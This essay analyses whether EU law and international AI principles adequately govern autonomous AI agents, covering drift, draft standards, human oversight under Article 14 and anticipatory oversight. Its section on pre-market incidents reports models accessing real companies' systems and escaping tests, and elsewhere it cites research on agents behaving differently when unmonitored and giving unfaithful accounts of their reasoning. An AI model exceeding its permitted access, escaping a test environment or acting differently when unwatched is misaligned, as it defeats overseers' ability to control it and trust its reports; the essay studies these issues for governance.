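An assessment describes the agent as it was at the time. A later change can require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), this is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

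Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change. An agent may choose among documented tools or use information from the current session. This does not count as a modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. An agent may also keep learning after deployment, for example by updating its model on the employer's hiring decisions. This may count as a substantial modification unless the initial assessment covered it. The third and hardest case is emergent drift, where behaviour shifts without anyone releasing an update.

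If the recruitment agent keeps notes between sessions, it might record after some months that managers in one department tend to turn down people with career breaks, and begin to score such people lower. The provider would have planned for the agent to have a memory, but not for this change in scoring. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's memory, tools and rules at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and triggering a reassessment when the difference passes a threshold. The company could use the saved versions to find and date the note, and would need them to distinguish a real change from the ordinary randomness of a language model.

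Some drift should be easy to detect with complete records. Suppose that 1,600 applicants a month have career breaks, and that the share who get an interview falls from 20 to 15 per cent. The monthly number of interviews drops from 320 to 240, a change that stands out because chance would typically move it by only about 16. In a sample of one application in twenty, the drop is from 16 to 12, which could easily be chance. Even with complete records, the change would go unnoticed unless somebody had thought to count career breaks.

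Testing every possible behaviour in advance is impractical. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with *k* tools that takes *n* steps can follow up to *k*<sup>*n*</sup> different paths. With six tools and ten steps, the maximum is about 60 million. Even if every application took a new path, the employer would need roughly 126 years to see them all. Tight permissions help a good deal. If the agent can choose between only two tools at each step, the maximum falls to 1,024.

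Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot meet the Act's requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring. When they wrote this in April 2026, the high-risk rules were due to apply in August, but the date for recruitment systems is now December 2027. A defender of the existing principles can accept the conclusion, because rules that prohibit the agent's sale already cover it.

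The concept of modification is a more awkward problem because EU product law developed it for separate events, such as a software update. When an agent's memory changes gradually, it is hard to say when the agent became a different product. Nannini and colleagues regard this poor fit with continuous adaptation as the deepest tension in the framework. They add that no one has yet published the methods a provider would need to prove that a group of cooperating agents stays within its assessed limits.

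### What the draft standards settle so far

Much of the missing detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this "presumption of conformity" applies only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

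The draft standard closest to Article 14, prEN 18229-1, originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to an entry from the Serbian standards institute ISS. The version released for public comment on 28 May 2026, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 1, covers only logging. Its catalogue entry gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the rules for recruitment begin. Human oversight now has its own draft, Part 3, which the German standards institute published on 7 August 2026 and opened to comments until 7 October (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)).

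The logging draft addresses drift fairly directly by requiring systems to record events that help identify a possible substantial modification. For the purposes of the Act, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs whether the system still matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Where harm would be irreversible, logs must last until someone can identify and attribute it. For rejected applicants, that could be much longer than the six months the employer must keep its logs.

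The contents list of the oversight draft suggests that it was written with fast systems in mind. The draft has clauses on how quickly a person must react, overloaded overseers, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Besides continuous monitoring, it provides for review after the fact and intervention triggered by alerts. The standard therefore seems likely to accept arrangements that AESIA advises against for high-risk systems, though the conditions are not clear from the list.

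Only the first standard in the series, on quality management, has a confirmed publication, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. Drafts on risk management and cybersecurity are also circulating. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure the standards bodies adopted to save time on several delayed drafts. If the public consultation ends positively, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. A sound objection about agents could therefore be submitted on time and still not be addressed in the edition that providers use first. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to ensure more openness in the bodies that write these standards (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development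 of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

Nannini and colleagues, working from the drafts of January 2026, also found that the series did not cover agents that delegate to other agents, build up memory across sessions, or find and connect to new tools while running. The new drafts may have narrowed these gaps, but all three abilities are ordinary features of agents.

### Agents that Article 14 does not reach

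Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and most agents that write code, research a market or manage someone's email are not high-risk. An email agent might delete ten years of correspondence or send a confidential file to the wrong client, but neither possibility would put it on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Other rules still apply to such agents. The Commission points to the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require safeguards in an agent's design. The GDPR applies if the agent handles personal data, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for many software products. But security rules protect a system from attackers and do not require an agent to avoid harming people when it is working normally. Nannini and colleagues think the EU's general product safety law probably does not cover pure software, and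 conclude that no EU regime fills this gap before a product goes on sale. The EU's revised product liability rules can help only after damage has occurred.

The OECD and UNESCO principles have no high-risk threshold, so they cover the email agent too. The claim that existing principles cover agents therefore still holds. But these principles don't bind companies, so they are less help to the client whose file was misdirected.

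The general-purpose AI Code of Practice addresses these agents through the models they use. Published in July 2025, the Code gives model providers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and tool use can determine whether it belongs to this group, and the Code's risk measures take agentic use into account.

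The Code also addresses who is responsible inside the company that makes the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people who hold these roles adequate staff, money, information and computing power. This is more specific than anything in Article 14 about the provider's own organisation. However, it concerns the model, and a provider could comply fully with the Code while a customer's email agent ran without human oversight.

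### Incidents before a product reaches the market

In September 2026, several incidents raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that companies are still testing. Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents, including one at the AI company Hugging Face. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) asked legal experts and officials what the EU could do about them.

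Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in law and technology at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act as "product legislation", built on concepts such as placing a product on the market. Since August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Gori saw no clear consensus on how such powers apply to an unreleased model. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin warned that a provider can say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He wanted regulators to clarify which preventive measures they could demand, perhaps including limits on internet access until a safety problem is solved.

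The Commission replied that it has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. These duties cover testing, but they do less to answer Gori's doubt about the regulator's powers. A recall does little about a model that was never on sale, even if its developer had a duty to control it.

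Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but that the AI Office lacks political backing, resources and expertise. One case supports him. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act already required, after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public service for sharing software. By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

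## The view that the principles were written for tools

Few critics claim that agents fall outside the AI Act. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) agree with the Commission that most agents count as AI systems under Article 3(1). They object that the Act treats an AI system as a finished object that affects the world through a human user, which is roughly what people mean by a tool. An agent acts on the world directly, and its behaviour depends on the environment it works in. The Act's duties apply to agents, but some of them may achieve very little.

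### Three assumptions about AI systems

Gardhouse and colleagues find three unstated assumptions in the Act: that a system's boundaries can be identified when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that the people responsible for it have clearly separate roles. They think these assumptions work for conventional AI, and arguably for systems that generate text or images, but can easily fail for agents.

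The boundary is hard to draw because an agent's abilities depend on its tools and permissions. If the employer connects the recruitment agent to its payroll system a year after buying it, the agent can start quoting salaries to applicants, even though nobody has changed the product. The Act's requirements depend mainly on a system's intended use, which may not reflect this difference. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the study dates from March 2023, when the Act was still a draft.

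They use an office shop to show how risk can shift with the setting. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its office, choosing stock, setting prices and trying to make a profit. Claude found suppliers competently, but it sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts when employees asked, and once promised to deliver goods in person in a blue blazer. A later version, with better models and a second agent as chief executive, did much better there. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An accurate assessment made at Anthropic would have badly misled the newspaper. Today's models are considerably stronger, so the particular mistakes may be out of date, but the difference between the two offices is harder to dismiss because both used the same system.

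Roles become blurred because no one company knows enough. The model's maker understands the model, the software company understands the product, and the employer understands its own hiring. The July 2026 amendments partly address this. When a buyer turns a general office agent into a high-risk recruitment system and so becomes its provider, the original seller must now hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But the seller owes none of this if it has clearly ruled out adapting the product for high-risk use. An employer that does so anyway takes on a provider's duties without a right to this help.

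### Whether the required oversight is possible

Gardhouse and colleagues are most critical of Article 14(4), the list of what overseers must be able to do. They argue that it naively assumes people can follow a system's relevant behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is feasible. For an emergency switch to trip automatically, someone must specify the triggering events in advance, which is difficult when an agent faces unfamiliar situations. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions leave none. They also cite research in which agents seemed to follow instructions when they expected monitoring and behaved differently when they did not, so even an attentive overseer could draw the wrong conclusions about how an agent behaves unmonitored.

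The European Commission's consolidated text is a little more flexible than this criticism suggests. It requires effective oversight of systems "during the period in which they are in use", and paragraph 4 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not require an overseer to follow each step as it happens. An overseer might satisfy the duty to monitor with a screen showing that rejections of one diploma have tripled since Friday, without reading the agent's reasoning.

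The critics have a stronger case about reversal. Under paragraph 4(d), an overseer must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Disregarding an output works if the system proposes something and waits, as a credit-scoring program does, but disregarding an email that has already been delivered does nothing. The drafters seem to have assumed a pause between the system's output and its effect, and an agent has that pause only if somebody builds it in.

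Another complaint, from Gardhouse and colleagues, is that although the provider must design oversight measures and tell the deployer about them, the deployer does not have to put them into practice. On their reading, the employer must appoint competent people, observe the system and suspend it when a risk appears. If the software company specified an hourly check of all rejections that involve foreign diplomas, the employer could appoint three well-trained overseers, never set up the check, and still comply.

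This probably goes too far. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use. Article 26(3) then preserves their freedom to organise resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that implementing them is not optional. Still, a duty inferred from two paragraphs is easier to resist than one stated plainly. The employer also has a motive to resist it, since close oversight is expensive and removes some of the reason for buying an agent.

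### What Gardhouse and colleagues would change

One of the three lessons Gardhouse and colleagues draw for lawmakers, in Europe and elsewhere, is that the EU AI Act focuses too much on individual models and systems. The Act classifies systems mainly by intended use and models mainly by capability, roughly measured by the computing power used in training. Neither classification changes when an employer gives an agent access to the company bank account. California and New York have instead placed their heaviest duties on large developers, which avoids the classification problem but can miss a very capable agent from a small company. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to look at the tools, permissions and interfaces around an agent, and to draw on the law that already governs them, such as contract, tort and financial regulation. They leave the details to future work.

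Another lesson is about what ethicists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them sees or answers for the whole. The Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers, and depends on information flowing between them. But whoever runs the diploma database that the recruitment agent consults may be none of these, and the Act relies mostly on contracts to bring such suppliers in. Supervision is also divided, with national authorities overseeing the recruitment agent and the AI Office overseeing the model inside it, unless one company made both, in which case the AI Office oversees both. As a start, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report under the Act. They also argue that companies further down the chain need the technical means to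 monitor and override an agent, because disclosures alone do not let anyone intervene.

Regulators receive most of their information before a product goes on sale, and periodic reports after that. The remaining lesson from Gardhouse and colleagues is that regulators should have continuing visibility into how agents behave in use, which takes staff and computers. In late 2025 the AI Office reportedly had 125 staff for all its work, against a target of 140. METR, a private organisation that almost exclusively evaluates the risks of agents built on advanced models, had 30. The experts who led the drafting of the general-purpose AI code wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone. Base pay for senior technical staff there ran from about $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute, which also has priority access to national supercomputers.

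A defender of the existing principles could accept nearly all of this. Brando Benifei thinks the legal powers are sufficient but the AI Office is too weak, and Gardhouse and colleagues write that better drafting alone cannot solve the monitoring problem. The two sides disagree on a narrower question, which is whether particular duties would still fail to serve their purpose if they were fully funded and enforced.

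### How the drafting changed

If the principles were written for tools, the drafts should show some sign of it. The record is mixed, and its earliest text was explicitly about systems acting on their own.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* appeared in March 2018, 13 months before the EU guidelines. The group, which advises the Commission, considered driverless cars, weapons, "software agents, such as bots in financial trade", and systems that impose fines. It noted that many such systems enter the world unsupervised and may do things their designers did not foresee. Some people in Brussels had therefore already imagined software that acts without a person approving each step.

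The group put "autonomous" in quotation marks because it reserved autonomy for persons, who can set their own norms and goals. It called the term "somewhat of a misnomer" for artefacts. It therefore held that people must be able to choose "whether, when and how to delegate decisions and actions" to technologies, which must be predictable and transparent enough for users to intervene or terminate them. It also thought it unethical to manage human beings the way one manages objects or data. A recruitment agent that rejects applicants without human involvement comes close to doing this.

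However, the group had narrow systems in mind. A trading bot of 2018 bought and sold shares and did not take on unrelated tasks. The statement addressed independence from human control, but not software that chooses its own intermediate tasks and passes them to other software.

In 2019 the OECD formally defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The European Commission used the same phrase in Article 3(1) of its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The phrase describes a tool fairly well, since the machine produces output for a purpose that a person has set.

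In November 2023 the OECD removed the phrase. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported the omission and noted that the OECD expected the EU to adopt the new wording. A news summary, *OECD's Revised AI Definition*, says the OECD wanted to cover systems that can learn new objectives. The final Act followed with "explicit or implicit objectives". In its explanation of the new definition, the OECD still maintains that objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who began the development process, even though some systems develop implicit sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems. This description fits the main recruitment agent fairly well when it tells its reference checker to look into a "dismissal".

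Two other changes between the proposal and the final Act support the same conclusion. The 2021 proposal called the company that operates a system its "user", while the Act calls it a "deployer", which better suits an employer whose agent runs all weekend. The Act also added a requirement to Article 14(3) that oversight be commensurate with a system's autonomy.

But legislators changed little in Article 14(4), which lists the abilities that overseers must have. The 2021 version already covered understanding the system, interpreting and overriding its output, and pressing a stop button. The main addition was that the system should come to a halt in a safe state. This is the best evidence for the critics' view, because legislators updated the definition as the technology changed but kept a list of abilities that dates from before companies sold agents built on language models.

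### Three meanings of "tool"

The word "tool" stayed in the text through all these revisions. The explanatory memorandum to the 2021 proposal said AI should be "a tool for people", and recitals 6 and 27 of the Act also use the word. Whether this wording makes the principles obsolete depends on which of three things it means.

The word "tool" could describe AI as something that does nothing until a person uses it. On that reading, the recitals are wrong about agents, and rules that depend on the description may no longer make sense. A company might argue that its agent is not a tool and so falls outside the principle. That argument would fail in court, because agents meet the binding definition in Article 3(1) and a recital cannot narrow an article. The wording does not favour the descriptive reading either, since Recital 6 states what AI *should* be. "Tool" also stayed in the text after "human-defined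 objectives" was removed, so it was probably not meant to describe systems whose every objective comes from a person.

The word "tool" could also set a condition that AI must meet. Recital 27 supports this reading most clearly, because it pairs being a tool that serves people with being a system that humans can appropriately control and oversee. On this reading, an agent that nobody can control breaches the principle rather than exposing a gap in it, just as a car without brakes breaches the rules on brakes. If the recruitment agent cannot stop its outside subagent from writing to former employers, the software company should change the agent or not sell it for recruitment.

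This reading is the most faithful to the text, but it makes the principle almost impossible to criticise. Whatever an agent does wrong, a defender can reply that the agent should not have been able to do it. That reply settles what the principle demands, but not whether anyone would discover a breach, which is the main concern of Gardhouse and colleagues. It is fairer to judge whether a gap exists by what compliance achieves. There is a gap if a provider can comply fully with a duty and the harm it was meant to prevent still happens. If the provider cannot comply, the duty is working and the product is unlawful.

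Finally, calling AI a tool could mean that it cannot bear responsibility. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies took this view in 2018, writing that moral responsibility "cannot be allocated or shifted to 'autonomous' technology". UNESCO's refusal to give AI systems legal personality expresses the same idea in law. The idea applies equally to agents, because it does not depend on how much they do unaided. An employer cannot escape responsibility for rejecting an applicant by saying that the agent decided. But this reading does not specify how much control the employer needs, and it can be unfair to individuals. The group worried that people might become "moral 'crumple zones'", placed in a system just to absorb the liability. Three overseers with 43 seconds per application could end up in that position.

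### Which duties carry over to agents

The table gives the results of this test for the main duties. A duty "carries over" if it does the same job for an agent as for a simpler system. It is "strained" if it does only part of that job or depends heavily on interpretation, and it "fails" if it no longer does the job in the circumstances given.

| Duty | Applied to an agent | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
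| Tell people that the system takes part in decisions about them (AI Act, Article 26(11)) | Carries over | The notice is the same however the system works |
| Provide a person who can reconsider a solely automated decision (GDPR, Article 22) | Carries over | The rule exists for decisions without human involvement |
| Appoint overseers with competence and authority (Article 26(2)) | Carries over | It concerns the people, not the system |
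| Have two people confirm a biometric match (Article 14(5)) | Carries over | The deployer must wait for them before letting an agent act |
| Keep responsibility with people or existing legal entities (UNESCO 35 and 68) | Carries over | More autonomy gives an agent no legal standing |
| Manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9) | Strained | It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information |
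| Make the system robust (Article 15) | Strained | The Act mostly has technical faults in view |
| Enable overseers to monitor and interpret the system (Article 14(4)(a) and (c)) | Strained | Speed, volume and unreliable accounts of its reasoning |
| Enable overseers to stop it in a safe state (Article 14(4)(e)) | Strained | Work may be half finished, some of it elsewhere |
| Monitor, suspend and report a risk (Article 26(5)) | Strained | It depends on the instructions and on someone noticing |
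| Assess the effects on fundamental rights before use (Article 27) | Strained | Behaviour may change between assessments |
| Explain an individual decision (Article 86) | Strained | The agent's stated reasons may not be the real ones |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Strained | The cause may lie in several companies' systems |
| Achieve and declare an appropriate level of accuracy (Article 15) | Fails for open-ended tasks | There is no agreed right answer to measure against |
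| Enable overseers to disregard, override or reverse output (Article 14(4)(d)) | Fails after an irreversible action | There is nothing left to reverse |
| Ensure that input data are representative (Article 26(4)) | Fails where the agent finds its own data | The deployer does not control them |

The duties that concern people and their relations with one another are the easiest to apply to autonomous agents. It is harder to apply duties that require someone to measure a system or to trace a result to one part of it.

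A company can comply with the accuracy requirement without achieving much. The software company can truthfully declare that its agent reads security licences correctly 98 per cent of the time, because there is a right answer to whether a licence is still valid. But choosing which 10 of 300 competent applicants deserve an interview is a judgement with no single right answer. Gardhouse and colleagues make the same point about an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. The separate consistency requirement doesn't solve this problem, because in practice assessors look at how accuracy or robustness varies over time. An employer could therefore receive impeccable figures for the part of the job that worried it least, which is a gap by the test above.

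Robustness comes closer to the right idea, because it concerns whether a system's behaviour holds up when conditions change. The Act's examples are backup systems and fail-safe plans, which help when a component breaks. But no component had broken at the German petrol stations that Gardhouse and colleagues mention, where researchers found that adaptive pricing algorithms had learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense. Article 15 also refers to errors that arise from a system's interaction with people and other systems, so a court could read it broadly to cover such cases. Article 9, which requires continuous risk management, would also help if the provider could have reduced the harm through the system's design.

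On the failure over reversal, however, the defenders of the existing principles have the better argument. A provider can restore the missing pause by having the agent queue its rejections for a day, or hold the doubtful ones for a person. The overseers can then disregard a rejection in the ordinary sense. If the software company leaves the pause out, it has arguably built a product that does not meet Article 14(4)(d), and the existing duty correctly covers the fault.

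The rule on input data leaves a gap because it binds deployers only to the extent that they control the data. That is reasonable for a program that scores files the employer uploads. But the reference checker decides whom to write to and what to ask, so the employer has little control over the data and therefore little duty. Suppose former employers abroad answer half as often as those at home, and the agent treats silence as a weak reference. The data would be badly unrepresentative, but the employer would have broken no rule about them. The provider's duties on data quality mainly concern training and test data, which could be balanced.

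The Act's procedure for correcting bias has a related weakness. A provider may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, but must then delete the data. Gardhouse and colleagues object that this assumes a single round of testing, whereas an agent that adapts would need repeated checks. A provider could run each check as a separate test, but it would have to collect the data again each time or find grounds for keeping them.

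The requirement for impact assessments fits agents poorly and does not cover many of them. Article 27 requires an assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that uses a recruitment agent would have to assess the agent's effects on applicants and update the assessment when circumstances change. The private employer in the example does not have to do one, whatever kind of system it uses, so this fault in the Act is not specific to agents.

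Explanations and incident reports both depend on knowing why something happened. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research showing that a model's account of its reasoning may not reflect what actually shaped its behaviour. An employer might therefore give an applicant a clear, polite explanation that it believes but that is false. Complete logs help to establish what the agent did, which is often enough to find a mistake such as the misread parental leave. They help less when the agent has weighed the facts oddly. For serious incidents, Article 73 does not require a provider to prove that the system caused the harm before reporting, because a reasonable likelihood is enough. The provider must still investigate, perhaps while another company holds half the evidence, and the Act does not specifically require it to report its findings.

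### The advisers' statement of November 2026

Each side can now quote the Commission's own advisers. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, dated 16 November 2026, is a joint statement by the chief scientific advisers and the European Group on Ethics, which also issued the 2018 statement. According to DG Humana, the Commission's news page called a joint statement from the two groups an unusual step. The advisers argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" because AI systems are becoming more capable, more autonomous and harder for societies to do without. Similarly, the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence calls agentic AI "a governance step change".

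Yet the advisers want the EU to keep its existing legislation without weakening it, to implement and enforce the AI Act effectively, and to let regulation evolve with the technology. Most of their additions would give Europe the capacity to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them, monitor them continuously, collect incident reports, and learn from near misses as well as failures. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend much the same for regulators. The advisers' proposals come only months after the EU postponed the rules they want enforced.

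Their advice on pace is the hardest to fit into the Act. They would let low-risk uses advance faster, but they want tougher tests, closer human supervision and working safeguards for "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments". The advisers thus list high autonomy and difficulty of reversal as separate grounds, each of which is enough on its own. Under the Act, autonomy affects how much oversight a system needs only once its use or product category has made it high-risk. An email agent that can delete years of correspondence would qualify on both of the advisers' grounds, although the Act does not class it as high-risk. Legislators would have to change which systems Article 14 covers to make that advice binding, because better enforcement of the present list would still leave the email agent out.

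## The view that control moves from actions to goals and limits

The two previous positions disagree about whether the law lets people watch an agent properly and step in when it goes wrong. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) think that watching and stepping in will not be enough for agents, however good the law is. If a person approves every action, the agent loses the autonomy that was the reason for using it. If people review only the overall pattern, they may find the harm after it has happened. They therefore propose adding anticipatory oversight, in which, before the agent acts, people set its goals, its limits and the conditions under which it must ask them.

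### What a review of single actions misses

The main example is a secretary agent that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention, processing dozens of items an hour. Over one week it declines several meetings, each for a decent reason, such as a slot that is already taken or a topic of marginal interest. But students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have booked, so the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision. She considers mentoring a central part of her job and would object to this pattern, but she would not see it from any single refusal.

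The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript about half a dozen times, each time to a fellow researcher who asked for it. She might have approved any one of these emails, but together they spread confidential work further than she would allow. She would learn this from a weekly summary only after the manuscript was out.

The student example is a weaker objection to ordinary review than the manuscript example, because a weekly count of refusals by type of requester would expose the problem while she could still rebook most of the meetings. But someone must first decide that refusals to students are worth counting, which is already a decision about the agent's priorities.

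### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues call the written record of such decisions a normative agenda. It covers the purposes of the delegation, the limits of the agent's authority, the values and commitments the agent should weigh when no rule settles a case, and the triggers that make it stop and hand over to a person. The group leader might write that supervision takes priority over press requests, that the agent may never send out unpublished work, and that it must ask her before declining a third student in one week.

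Other facts can outweigh the values and commitments, but not the limits. For instance, the agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not one from an old collaborator who is writing for a newspaper. Baum and colleagues think that no list of rules could cover all such cases, since the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. They ask her to write down what she can and treat the result as provisional. Much of what she writes down comes from her roles as a supervisor, employee and grant holder, which carry duties she did not invent. Those duties can conflict, as when a student urgently needs her on the day a funder expects a report.

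The agenda then goes through a repeated cycle. In the specification phase she writes or revises it, perhaps after trying a draft on simulated correspondence. In the action phase the agent works under it. Training shapes how the agent responds to reasons, while mechanisms such as tool limits and automatic tripwires restrict what it can do. In the inspection phase she compares what happened with what she wrote. She may discover a commitment she never wrote down, or that the agent had to choose between two values she never ranked. People affected by the agent may also object to what it did. She then revises the agenda accordingly.

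Setting an AI system's goals and limits differs from ordinary product design because people can revise them later, according to Baum and Laux (2026) in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They give the example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to correct it. A person who can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, and readjust it after seeing how they perform, still has some control over them. The setting is just part of the design if nobody can change it during the system's life.

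Some software developers already work roughly like this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of developers who use coding agents, found that their oversight began before they typed a prompt. They anticipated failures, configured the agents to prevent specific mistakes, and revised plans with the agents before work started. They still monitored and reviewed the work after that. Developers can often run the code to see whether it works, an advantage that most overseers lack.

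### An agenda for the recruitment agent

A short agenda for the recruitment agent might contain the following:

- Purpose: find qualified applicants for each post before the closing date. If speed conflicts with fairness to an applicant, fairness comes first.
- Limits: the agent may score CVs, schedule interviews and send rejections. It may not withdraw offers or search applicants' social media, and it may ask former employers only about dates and duties.
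- Values to weigh: a career break does not count against anyone. An unfamiliar qualification is not a missing one, and a former employer's silence is not a bad reference.
- When to stop and ask: the agent holds a rejection for a person if the decision depends on a disputed fact or a qualification it has rarely seen. Once it has rejected ten people with the same foreign diploma within 24 hours, it holds all further rejections of people with that diploma.

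This agenda would have prevented some of the earlier mistakes and limited others. The reference checker could not have asked a former employer about a "dismissal" that was really parental leave. Misreading the diploma would still have harmed some applicants. If 2 per cent of applicants hold it, an agent processing 55 applications an hour would reach its tenth mistaken rejection about nine hours after the error began, at around three on Saturday morning. Ten people would receive a mistaken email, compared with about 70 by Monday morning if the agent had no trigger at ten rejections.

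Every trigger takes staff time, so whoever sets the thresholds also decides how much human attention applicants get. The three overseers have 480 hours a month between them. At ten minutes a file, they could decide 2,880 held cases, or 7.2 per cent of the 40,000 applications, with no time left for anything else. If the triggers caught 3 per cent, the held cases would take 200 hours and leave 280 for inspecting patterns and revising the agenda. If the agenda made the agent stop at every doubt, it would bring back the volume problem it was meant to solve.

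### Supervision, reasons and distance

The engineering side of the idea comes from Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated machines. As Baum and colleagues summarise his work, a supervisor plans the task, teaches the computer the plan, monitors the work, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. Monitoring becomes less practical as automation increases, and people are bad at sustaining it anyway. Baum and colleagues therefore shift the supervisor's effort to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

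Managers have always delegated in a similar way, but they have help that an agent's user cannot count on. A new employee picks up unwritten norms from colleagues, and a manager can ask her whether she understands why something matters and correct her if she doesn't. Baum and colleagues think that talking to an agent is not guaranteed to change how it behaves later. The agenda therefore has to include what a good employee would learn on the job.

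The philosophical side comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" without explaining in detail what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so that it would act differently if these changed. The paper describes a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. A CV reader could fail in the same way if it had learned to recognise the usual layout of a domestic CV instead of the qualifications on it, and its results would look excellent until it had to assess foreign applicants.

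The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commander's responsibility, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. None of them meets the condition. The recruitment case would be similar if the software company knew that its agent handled foreign diplomas poorly, while the personnel director accepted responsibility for hiring but did not know about this weakness.

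Neither condition requires the person in control to be close to the action in time or place, which makes the theory useful for anticipatory oversight. But a system that meets both conditions is not necessarily good. An employer could write an agenda to avoid hiring older people, and an agent that followed it faithfully would be under meaningful human control. The theory does not rule this out, so discrimination law would have to prevent it.

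In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) refined the tracking condition by ordering reasons by how closely they bear on a system's behaviour. A reason to brake now is immediate, while a driver's plan to get home safely is more distant. A self-driving car might respond well to every immediate reason and still drive in a hurried way the driver never wanted. The secretary agent has the same fault, because it finds a good reason for each refusal but neglects the commitment to mentoring. Baum and colleagues see the agenda as a way to make an agent respond to distant reasons as well.

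Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also criticise a common engineering idea of control, on which someone controls a vehicle as long as it follows her general plans. They object that this can count people as in control when they hold only "very loose reins". An employer who gave an agent only the agenda "hire good people fairly" would be in that position. An agenda's limits and triggers have to be specific enough to change what the agent does in a particular case.

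### Answering without being at fault

Anticipatory oversight raises the question of who is responsible for harm, since the person who wrote the agenda neither saw nor chose the action that caused it. Baum and colleagues apply Kiener's idea of strict moral answerability, under which the person who wrote the agenda owes an explanation for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. She owes it to the people affected, such as the student who never got a meeting, even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed the options.

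A person can owe an answer for what happened without deserving blame for it. The group leader may be able to justify what happened by explaining that the declined meetings were less urgent. Or she may have an excuse, because the agenda fell short in a way she could not reasonably have known about. She is open to blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse.

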